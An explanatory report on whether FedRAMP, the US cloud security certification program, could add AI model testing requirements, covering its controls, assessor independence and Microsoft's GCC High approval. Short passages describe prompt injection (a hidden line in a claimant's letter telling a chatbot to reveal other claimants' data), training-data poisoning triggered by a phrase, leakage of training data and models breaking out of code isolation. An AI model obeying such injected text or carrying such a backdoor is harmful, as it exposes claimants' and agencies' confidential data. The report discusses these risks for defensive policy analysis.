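# FedRAMP and AI model testing: whether the US cloud security program could carry testing requirements

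## What is FedRAMP, and what would it mean to put AI model testing into it?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government program that checks the security of commercial cloud services before federal agencies use them. A cloud service runs on a company's own machines, and customers reach it over the internet. It may be raw computing power, a platform for building software, or a finished application. Most commercial AI models reach agencies this way, so a federal employee who asks a chatbot a question is usually sending government text to a company's data center. FedRAMP's rules concern whether that data center and the software around it can keep the text safe. Some proposals would also have the program cover the model itself, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or invents facts when it summarizes a case file.

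### From separate reviews to a shared one

Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting that agency's information. Each agency that wanted a cloud service therefore had to assess it and formally accept the risk of using it, even if another agency had already done so. In December 2011, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tried to end this repetition. In OMB's *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (2011), the federal chief information officer, Steven VanRoekel, cited duplicated effort, inconsistency and wasted money as reasons for a common program.

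Under the 2011 memo, every provider had to meet the same set of security requirements, drawn from a catalog of controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Accredited outside firms checked whether the provider met them. The chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA, the government's central purchasing agency) formed a Joint Authorization Board, which reviewed the evidence and could grant provisional approval. The security plan, the assessor's report, a schedule for fixing known flaws and a monitoring plan then went into a shared repository, where other agencies could read them instead of commissioning their own assessments. Agencies had to use the program for all their cloud services, with a two-year grace period for services they already had.

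The program rested on this memo for eleven years. At the end of 2022, Congress put the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which placed it in GSA, created a FedRAMP Board and told OMB to define which services it covers. (How far the Act's powers extend beyond security is a separate legal question.) In July 2024, OMB's memo M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, rescinded the 2011 memo. By then the program had approved just over 300 services, and OMB wanted a marketplace of "many thousands". FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the overhaul known as 20x to M-24-15. The overhaul began in early 2025 and favors automated evidence over written documents.

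M-24-15 also defines what the program covers. Cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf are in scope. Search engines, social media platforms, classified systems, and systems that a single agency builds on cloud infrastructure only for its own operations are excluded. A commercial chatbot into which staff paste documents is clearly in scope. An agency that downloads a freely available model and runs it on rented servers would probably need those servers to be certified, but the model would not require a new certification.

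### Who does what

A program office inside GSA, under the FedRAMP Director, runs the process and grants certifications. The FedRAMP Board sets the requirements that the office applies. OMB appoints up to seven Board members in consultation with GSA, including at least one each from GSA, Homeland Security and Defense. OMB does not expect the Board to approve individual products.

The Board's composition matters for any plan to expand what FedRAMP covers. GSA's *FedRAMP Board Launched to Support Safe, Secure Use* (2024) announced the first members in May 2024, and everyone listed in Nextgov's *GSA names 7 leaders to inaugural FedRAMP board* (2024) held an information technology or cybersecurity post, at agencies from the Air Force to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Those posts fit the expertise M-24-15 calls for in cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy and risk management. OMB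 may add other fields, so it could appoint someone who knows how to evaluate AI models.

OMB makes the policy and sets the scope. NIST writes the standards, and the Board's requirements must be consistent with them. Providers, the companies that offer the services, seek certification and keep the evidence for it up to date. Independent assessors, which are accredited outside firms, examine the providers' security. Agencies are the customers, and they often also act as agency sponsors, which means backing a provider's application and doing much of the work. Under the 2011 memo, a provider without a sponsor could instead ask the Joint Authorization Board for a provisional approval, though that board took up services in order of priority. M-24-15 replaced that structure and allows the FedRAMP Director to sign certifications without a sponsor for services that several agencies could reasonably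 be expected to use.

### Certification and the authorization to operate

A FedRAMP Certification is the program's finding that a cloud service meets FedRAMP's security rules. An authorization to operate, or ATO, is an individual agency's decision to accept the risk of using a system. The certification supports the ATO but doesn't replace it, so an official at each agency still has to sign the ATO and is accountable for the consequences.

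Certification reduces the work an agency must do before it approves a service. By law, the agency must presume that the security assessment in a certified service's file is adequate for the agency's use, at or below the level of sensitivity the certification covers. The agency can set the presumption aside if it shows a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements or finds the file wholly or substantially deficient, but it must record its reasons. In the sponsored route, an agency assesses and approves the service first, and the program then decides whether the file is good enough for other agencies to rely on.

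FedRAMP staff complain in *What's Changing in 2026* that "far too many people", inside and outside government, mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. Partly for this reason, the program changed its vocabulary in the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook that began to take effect on July 4, 2026. The table lists the old terms beside the new ones and matches classes to levels using a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

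| Until 2026 | Now | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP Certification | The program's finding that a service meets its security rules |
| Low, Moderate, High | Class B, C, D | Levels of assurance, from lowest to highest |
| No equivalent | Class A | An entry level for providers working toward a higher class |
| Third-party assessment organization (3PAO) | Independent assessor | The accredited outside firm that checks a provider's security |
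| Continuous monitoring | Ongoing certification | What a provider must keep doing to stay certified |
| System security plan | Certification package overview and security decision record | The provider's account of its security choices |
| Authorization to operate (ATO) | Authorization to operate (ATO) | An agency's own decision to accept the risk of a system |

FedRAMP limits access to the federal market, but it restricts agencies' use of a service more than the signing of a contract. Agencies must obtain and maintain a certification for any service within the program's scope. No rule forbids companies from offering uncertified services, and an agency may make certification a condition of winning a contract only where enough vendors can compete or an exception to the competition rules applies. M-24-15 also provides for temporary authorizations, which let agencies pilot a new service for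 up to twelve months. Still, a provider with no prospect of certification has little to sell to agencies.

Compliance has also been uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Cloud Security* (2024) that nine agencies were using cloud services without FedRAMP approval, and that OMB had still not acted on an earlier recommendation to monitor compliance properly. The same audit found that large agencies' use of the program grew by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023. Most of the pressure on providers is therefore real, but the effect of any requirement placed in FedRAMP would depend on how well agencies comply with the program.

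### What model testing means

Model testing evaluates what an AI model can do and how it behaves, not the security of the service that hosts it. A service can fully protect its customers' data and still host a model that writes malicious software for anyone who asks.

Some model tests look for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could hack. The tasks included developing exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), rated the model significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking. Other tests cover chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test problems from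 the company Scale AI meant to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry.

Other tests measure whether a model does government work reliably. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out AI models before their agencies buy. In March 2026, it agreed with a center at NIST to develop better ways of evaluating these models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the partners will measure performance, security and function in the real workflows of the platform's users. GSA says they will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. In a hypothetical test, testers might collect several hundred letters that a benefits office has already answered, have a model draft replies, and count how many replies misstate a rule.

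The difference between these tests affects how well each would suit FedRAMP, whose efficiency depends on many agencies using the same finding. A model's skill at writing exploits is much the same whichever department uses it, so agencies could share one result. But the danger is mostly to the public at large, while FedRAMP's purpose is to protect federal information. Reliability concerns the agency directly, but it varies with the task. A model that answers benefits letters well may be poor at reading customs forms, so one office's finding may be of little use to another.

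### CAISI and its voluntary agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, does more than any other federal body to test frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, was re-established as CAISI in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work includes unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

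CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to hand one over. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

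Developers have voluntarily given the government more access than an ordinary customer would get, but they may also decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the results. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, kept the voluntary approach. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, but does not require a license. The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

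CAISI's position had become less settled by the autumn. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described a small center without a permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research and whose officials had begun to report informally to a White House office. The center still issues guidance. A NIST draft, open for comment until February 2027, sets out practices for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The draft shows that some of the measuring methods are still being worked out, which matters for anyone who would make test results a condition of sale.

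### Precedent and vehicle

A testing condition is a rule that a provider must submit a model to testing, or show test results, before or while selling to agencies. The rule need not set a passing score, and without one it demands less of providers. FedRAMP figures in the argument for a testing condition in two ways, which supporters can easily confuse.

Using FedRAMP as a precedent would mean that the government builds a separate program for AI models on the same plan, with common requirements, accredited outside testers and a shared file of results that every agency could use. The case for this depends on whether FedRAMP's assessors are independent, whether it rejects weak products, and whether it can keep pace with the number of applicants. A new program could have its own legal basis, so the case does not depend on what the FedRAMP Authorization Act permits.

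Officials could put AI model testing into FedRAMP by adding a condition to its existing certification process. A company seeking certification for an AI service would supply its security evidence as it does now, and would also have to show that CAISI or another approved body had tested the model. The advantage is that companies already apply for certification. OMB's policy also discourages separate government versions of commercial services, so a test prompted by a federal sale would often examine the same model that the public uses. But the condition would reach only companies that want federal business. The test might also come late, because a commercial service is often already on sale when the company applies for certification, whereas CAISI does much of its testing before release. The officials who run this security program would also need legal authority to require something other than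 security.

The evidence may favor one use of FedRAMP and count against the other. For example, a long queue for certification would be a serious objection to adding another step to the existing process, but the designers of a new program could study that queue and plan for more testers.

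## What does a FedRAMP assessment examine, and what does it leave out about an AI model?

A FedRAMP assessor checks how well a service protects government data. The program's rules do not require the assessor to judge whether an AI model's answers are true or dangerous. This is clearest in Rev5, the certification route that predates 20x, because it divides the assessment into named security controls from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53.

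### The Rev5 route, step by step

A provider starts by finding an agency sponsor, and FedRAMP advises having a fully working system by then. The provider can also hire an assessor for an optional readiness check, which shows potential sponsors how close the service is to meeting the requirements.

The security category then determines how many controls apply. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, the category depends on how much harm would follow if the information lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. GAO explains that the harm to an agency's operations, assets or people would be limited at the Low level, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High. Law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems are typically High. About three-quarters of the authorizations that large agencies were using in April 2023 were at Moderate. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview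 Presentation* lists 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High.

The provider then draws the system boundary, which encloses everything the assessor will examine. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* requires the boundary to include whatever is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider writes a security plan for the system inside the boundary, describing the controls already in place and those it still intends to add.

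An independent assessor hired by the provider writes a test plan, tests the system and reports the results with a recommendation. The provider must not change the service during the assessment. The control lists for every class include a penetration test, in which testers attack the system as an intruder would. The lists for Class C and above add an independent attack team and red team exercises, which are simulated attacks on the whole organization.

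After the tests, the provider draws up a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses it has not yet fixed and a schedule for fixing them. The provider and assessor meet with the sponsor to go over the results. Some weaknesses may remain permanently, and FedRAMP (2026) uses the term "accepted vulnerability" for one that the provider does not intend to fully mitigate. A service can therefore win certification with known flaws, as long as the provider discloses them in the file and the agency accepts the risk. A testing condition without a passing score would work similarly.

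The sponsor reads the file, may ask for more testing, and signs its ATO. FedRAMP staff then do what FedRAMP calls a "cursory review". They check that the file is complete and that the same weaknesses appear in all the documents that should list them. They can also ask the provider to close a technical gap before approving the certification.

During the continuous monitoring that follows, each month the provider sends its customer agencies an updated list of weaknesses, the raw results of its vulnerability scans, and any requests to make significant changes. An independent assessor returns once a year. Each agency is responsible for reviewing this material, though agencies that share a provider can review it together.

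FedRAMP is retiring the sponsored version of this route and will stop taking applications for it on June 11, 2027. It already describes Rev5 as a legacy process. In the version without a sponsor, FedRAMP's reviewers examine the assessor's work more closely. Both versions use the same control lists.

### What the controls protect

Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means the agency can access it when needed. At a benefits office, a thief who copies a claimant's file violates confidentiality, an intruder who changes the claimant's bank details violates integrity, and an outage on payment day disrupts availability.

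A chatbot can do a lot of damage without compromising the security of the data its provider protects. FedRAMP acknowledged this limit of its assessments in January 2024, in a draft plan for moving certain AI services up its queue. According to FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), an authorization considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of that data, and "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of the service. Agencies were to judge the functionality themselves and, for generative AI, to consult their chief AI officers. The draft asked providers for scores on public AI benchmarks, but only to decide which products qualified for priority.

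Two sentences after that disclaimer, however, FedRAMP reserved the option to require extra information about a new technology, such as performance metrics and responsible use policies. So even in 2024 the program's staff distinguished certifying a model's quality from requiring a provider to disclose information about it. A testing requirement with no passing score would count as disclosure. The draft could not settle whether the law allows such a requirement.

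### A chatbot, part by part

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to agencies and seeks Class C (formerly Moderate). A benefits officer logs in, pastes in a claimant's file and asks for a summary. The table compares the parts of that service with the control lists in FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules (2026). The lists contain no controls specific to AI, so the last two rows involve some interpretation.

| Part of the service | What an assessor checks at Class C | Coverage |
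|---|---|---|
| Login | Multi-factor authentication, acceptance of government identity cards, lockout after failed attempts | Covered |
| Stored prompts | Encryption, backups, retention, where the data is kept | Covered |
| Logs | Which events the provider records, who can read or alter the records, how long it keeps them | Covered |
| Servers | Secure settings, scans for known flaws, repairs, physical access, power and fire protection | Covered |
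| Model weights | Who can reach the file, and whether anyone has altered it | Touched |
| Model behavior | Nothing directly, though input checks and penetration tests may reach some of it | Mostly ignored |

The first four rows would look much the same for an email service. Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, are stored on a server as a large file. If the company runs the model itself, it uses that file to process every prompt, so the file belongs inside the boundary. Class C includes integrity checks, which can reveal that someone has swapped or edited the file but can't show that it was sound to begin with. If an attacker had corrupted the training data so that the model misbehaved on a certain phrase, the resulting file would still pass. NIST's catalog has a control for provenance, the record of where a component came from, but FedRAMP's lists omit it at every class.

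The company might instead rent its model from another developer and send each prompt to that developer. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider that does this to document how and why it uses the outside resource and what it has done to reduce the potential impact on federal data. The provider doesn't have to document how the developer tested the model.

The lists cover model behavior least. Every list from Class B up includes emergency lighting and protection against water damage, but none includes output filtering, the catalog's control for checking that a program produces what it should. The omission makes sense in a program designed for data centers and office software, but it leaves an assessor with little reason to read the chatbot's answers.

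### Four tests on that map

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. A claimant might send in a letter with a line in white type telling the chatbot to include other claimants' details in its reply. If that works, the office has lost confidential data, and the model's behavior counts as a security flaw by FedRAMP's own standard. FedRAMP's controls only partly address this problem. Input validation, which starts at Class C, works well on a field that should contain only a date, but a chatbot accepts any sentence, and the malicious one is in ordinary English. A penetration tester could try the attack, and a good one probably would. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also requires providers to keep looking for vulnerabilities using appropriate techniques, which could reasonably include testing for prompt injection. But no control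 on the lists names prompt injection, so coverage would depend on the tester.

FedRAMP's controls partly cover data leakage. Class C has controls to stop one agency's prompts from reaching another customer through shared storage. But a model can also leak data it was trained on. If the company trained a later version on agencies' prompts, that version might reveal a claimant's details to a stranger even if every login check and encryption key worked as intended. The control for preventing exfiltration, meaning the removal of data from a system, applies only at Class D. Class C does require monitoring for covert exfiltration, but a name in the middle of a normal reply would be hard to spot in network traffic. Testing whether a model repeats private text would therefore be a behavioral test that FedRAMP could justify on security grounds.

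The assessment doesn't cover false answers. If the chatbot tells the officer that a claimant missed a deadline when the file shows otherwise, the claimant may lose a payment, but the file is intact. The case is less clear when the chatbot can write to the agency's records, because a false answer then becomes a false record. That could fairly be called a loss of integrity, but integrity controls mostly guard against unauthorized changes, and the chatbot had permission to write to the records.

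A model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is furthest from what FedRAMP protects. An employee with a valid account who gets useful instructions for culturing a pathogen has exposed no government record. Hacking skill can be closer to the program's concerns, because some chatbots run code on the provider's servers, and an attacker who took control of such a model could use its skill to attack the system that hosts it. An assessor would check the isolation around that code, since process isolation is on every FedRAMP control list, but would not measure how good the model is at breaking out.

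Tests for prompt injection and leakage would probably be the easier model tests to add to FedRAMP, because they extend work that assessors already do. Adding tests for accuracy or weapons knowledge would probably be harder, since FedRAMP would need a purpose beyond protecting federal data.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST has started to work out how its security controls apply to AI through overlays, which adapt its general catalog to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, changing them or explaining how to apply them. It published a concept paper in August 2025. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST gave the project this title in October 2026 to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence"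 with "super intelligence" in agencies' vocabulary.

The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) released in January. It covers eleven controls and uses two examples, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants' resumes. Six of the controls are already on FedRAMP's Class C list, and Class D adds a seventh, so much of the change would be in how assessors interpret controls they already use.

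One example is the impact analysis control, which appears at every FedRAMP class and requires a provider to consider the security effects of a change before making it. NIST would have the analysis cover model behavior as well, because a small configuration change can introduce bias or make a model's outputs less accurate. A security review would then cover accuracy under a control that FedRAMP already imposes. Elsewhere in the outline, NIST recommends testing whether an attacker can extract training data by using the application, and suggests screening inputs for system commands, much as programmers screen for malicious database queries.

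Of the controls in the outline, the one on quality metrics comes closest to a model test with a passing score. FedRAMP's lists do not include it. NIST's text says organizations should not expect to deploy a model that falls short of their metrics, which may cover its reliability and its resistance to known attacks. Each organization would set its own passing score.

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish a full draft of the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026, follow it with the generative AI volume, and finalize the series in 2027 if resources allowed. At the start of December 2026, the project's page still listed only the concept paper and the January outline, so agencies that buy chatbots have no NIST overlay written for that use.

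A finished overlay would not automatically bind FedRAMP providers. NIST invites organizations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. When NIST changes the control catalog itself, FedRAMP updates its control lists without a separate public comment period, but it intends to carry over only each control's family, name and number. It then adds its own settings and guidance. Nearly all of the AI material in the January outline is explanatory discussion, which FedRAMP would not copy. To make that material binding, FedRAMP would have to write it into its Rev5 controls guidance, which providers must follow, and do something equivalent for 20x.

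Even then, the overlays would do little to address weapons risks. NIST has focused them on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. It has also suggested linking its security controls to separate draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which would begin to bring tests for dangerous capabilities into the catalog. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists that work as "resources pending".

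## How independent are the assessors, and does the program refuse weak products?

The firms that assess cloud services for FedRAMP must pass checks themselves, but the companies they assess choose and pay them. FedRAMP refuses some weak products, but in 2024 it approved a large Microsoft service after its own reviewers had said they could not vouch for it.

### How a firm becomes an assessor

A firm first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body that checks laboratories and inspection firms. A2LA applies ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection organizations, and R311, a document with requirements specific to FedRAMP. A2LA says a firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity inspection program before FedRAMP will consider it. A2LA then sends FedRAMP a recommendation, and FedRAMP decides whether to recognize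 the firm.

To stay recognized, a firm needs a favorable A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years. Under the rules in force since July, FedRAMP (2026) also requires the firm to complete at least two assessments every two years, report any foreign ownership or influence, and prevent the provider from influencing its findings. If a firm doesn't meet the requirements, FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan or revoke its recognition, and a firm that loses recognition twice can't get it back.

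An assessor may not assess a cloud service within two years of advising on it. The rule applies to each service separately, so a firm could apparently advise a company on one product while assessing another.

Accreditation is better evidence of how a firm is run than of its expertise. FedRAMP's *Finding an Assessor* calls recognition a "minimum bar" and warns providers that neither A2LA nor FedRAMP reviews a firm's expertise in much depth.

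The FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public directory, lists every recognized firm, but a few firms do much of the work. Schellman (2026) announced in April that it had assessed 200 services. For comparison, the Marketplace showed 557 certified services in November. Another assessor, Coalfire, links itself to just over half of the recorded uses of FedRAMP files (5,950 of 11,738). The two firms' figures come from their own marketing and measure different things, but they suggest that FedRAMP would find it hard to drop either firm. Outsiders can no longer easily check Coalfire's share, because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures in July 2026.

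### Who chooses and pays

FedRAMP has providers hire the assessors mainly to save public money. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that this arrangement makes the provider pay for the initial assessment and spares the program from running a large assessment operation. FedRAMP advises providers to interview several assessors and compare two or three proposals, including their prices. An assessor known for finding many problems could therefore lose business to a more lenient one. But assessors also have reasons to be thorough, because they can lose their recognition and because their clients face delays when FedRAMP sends back a sloppy file.

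FedRAMP doesn't know how much assessments cost. The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires it to review these costs regularly, but in January 2026 *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* said that FedRAMP had no insight into them and proposed that firms report them. The next month, *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* announced that FedRAMP would not adopt the proposal. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether an assessor depends heavily on one client.

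In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Dudley and Burke (2026) reported that FedRAMP knew about the conflict of interest. They wrote that the program worked around it by encouraging assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence what they were unwilling to tell their clients or write in official reports. People who had worked with FedRAMP said this back channel revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but acknowledged that it undermined the purpose of having independent assessors.

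GSA replied that the system creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. It didn't answer questions about the back channel, but said assessors should put problems in a formal finding so that the provider can fix them. Assessors should do that, but FedRAMP would have had little need for a back channel if it had been confident that they all did.

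Under rules changed in 2026, FedRAMP itself completes the official assessment for certifications without an agency sponsor, and the assessor no longer recommends whether to certify the service. This removes the statement a client would most want to influence. However, the assessor still examines the evidence and describes what it found, and the provider keeps that description in its own file. FedRAMP expects the assessor to verify that the provider hasn't changed the meaning of the findings.

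Even an assessor with no financial ties can be misled. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who, prosecutors allege, hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government.

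### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government information. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, after an outside assessment and its own evaluation, and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP began its review in April 2020.

The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show how information moves between servers and where the system encrypts it. Microsoft said producing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the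 program, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams, though the reviewers had sent a template. The reviewers never moved on to services other than Exchange.

A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 Microsoft's assessor, Coalfire, and its replacement, Kratos, both privately told the program that they too could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Both recommended the product anyway, the reviewer said. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram that FedRAMP's requirements called for. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

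In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already approved. After a call with a White House official, Brian Conrad, the program's interim director, believed he had support for standing firm. That October, he ended the review of GCC High after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

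Bergin objected on Microsoft's behalf at a meeting in December 2023, arguing that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, who had approved GCC High in 2020, sided with Microsoft. Bergin later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted an assessor it had approved, it should raise that with the assessor. This is a fair complaint about the program's design, but disciplining Kratos could not show the reviewers how Microsoft protected the data.

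Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High with a new team. The team got through only Exchange Online and Teams, where it found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

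Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the second team's criticisms, and has met the conditions. It hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hire was unrelated to decisions about GCC High.

ProPublica's account draws on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous. It does not report a break-in at GCC High. Its evidence shows that the government could not verify the service's security, but not that the service was insecure. In 2025, Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had helped maintain the department's Microsoft systems, an arrangement Microsoft also used in GCC High. Microsoft's written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, which suggests the file was incomplete. The company says it told department officials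 about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

### Why the refusal did not last

The second team explained in its summary why rejection was unattractive: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." By then defense contractors were using it too. FedRAMP had contributed to this dependence by letting agencies deploy the service during the review and by listing it as "in process" on the Marketplace, which amounted to free advertising.

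Dependence was one of several causes. In an April 2026 follow-up, ProPublica also blamed FedRAMP's lack of resources, and Microsoft is an unusually powerful supplier. Conrad ended the review even though agencies were already using the product, but their dependence on it made that decision hard to sustain, because the Justice Department would have been responsible for a system that the program had publicly declined to approve.

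FedRAMP has been stricter when rejecting a product would cause less disruption. Its first 20x pilot, which tested the newer certification route in 2025, did not require an agency sponsor. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions, of which the program had reviewed 13 by the end of the phase. "Too many of them were not good enough," Waterman said, according to MeriTalk. A rejected submission did not qualify its provider for the next phase. But these applicants also had less influence than Microsoft, so the comparison can't separate the effect of agencies' dependence on a product from the effect of company size.

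The program also threatens to revoke the certification of services that agencies already use. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) named ten certified services that faced revocation, including products from Accenture and CGI. Their providers had failed to answer its emails, even after it asked their agency customers for help. A provider could avoid revocation by submitting a plan to fix the problem by the end of August, and the FedRAMP Marketplace still showed at least one of the ten as certified in September. It is easy to establish whether a company answered an email, and the failure is easy to fix. By contrast, Microsoft's dispute was about how much evidence was enough, and its software was so complex that its own engineers had struggled to map it.

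These cases support a limited version of the claim that it is hard to refuse a product once agencies depend on it. FedRAMP can enforce a clear rule when compliance is easy. It has more trouble when the standard is disputed, the remedy is slow and an agency would have to replace a system it uses every day. A testing requirement would be easier to enforce if the test came before agencies adopted a model and the rule set a date after which missing evidence counted as failure.

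GSA now describes a role for FedRAMP that leaves it less room to refuse weak products. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP exists to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough, not to make that judgment for them. OMB's 2024 memo had called for an expert program that could analyze and validate providers' claims. Under GSA's description, each agency is responsible for turning down weak services, and many agencies lack the staff to examine a file closely.

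Some in the industry would reduce the program's role further. Coalfire asks in a commentary whether FedRAMP should stop reviewing files that agencies have already approved, since an accredited assessor and the agency have both examined them. For GCC High, this change would have removed the only reviewers who formally objected.

### What a model evaluator would need

A FedRAMP assessor checks whether the provider did what it documented and whether that produced the intended result. FedRAMP expects the assessor to inspect the system, watch live processes, question engineers and test their explanations. For example, if a provider claims to encrypt stored prompts, the assessor can check the settings and try to read a stored file. A second competent assessor should reach the same conclusion.

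It is harder to establish whether a chatbot can write a working exploit. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. The model may also have refused, in a way a determined attacker could get around. An evaluator has to know how to draw out a model's abilities, how many attempts to allow and whether a test resembles a real attack. Tests for weapons risks also need people who know biology or chemistry. FedRAMP suggests that providers look for assessors with professional certificates in information security, auditing, ethical hacking and the major cloud platforms.

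Cloud assessors could still do part of the work. They know how to trace evidence, check who can reach a file of model weights and attack an application. For the rest, they would have to hire or retrain people. Assessors have told FedRAMP that the cost of training junior staff was limiting the growth of their teams.

Assessors who test AI models would also need more freedom than FedRAMP now gives them. In its 2026 guidance, FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", which are requirements that are not in its written rules. This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but a model evaluator often learns what to test next only after seeing how the model behaves.

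Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Beyond testing a finished model, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices across the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Depending on the audit, they might see the model's internal workings, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

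Not every audit would go this deep, so the proposal by Brundage and colleagues defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach Level 2 soon, where auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet, so no auditor could currently meet a legal requirement for either.

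A scale like this might have helped with GCC High. An assessor that couldn't see how Microsoft encrypted data could have reported low assurance, and agencies would have known how little weight to give its recommendation. FedRAMP gave a similar warning in its cover report, but only after the service had spread.

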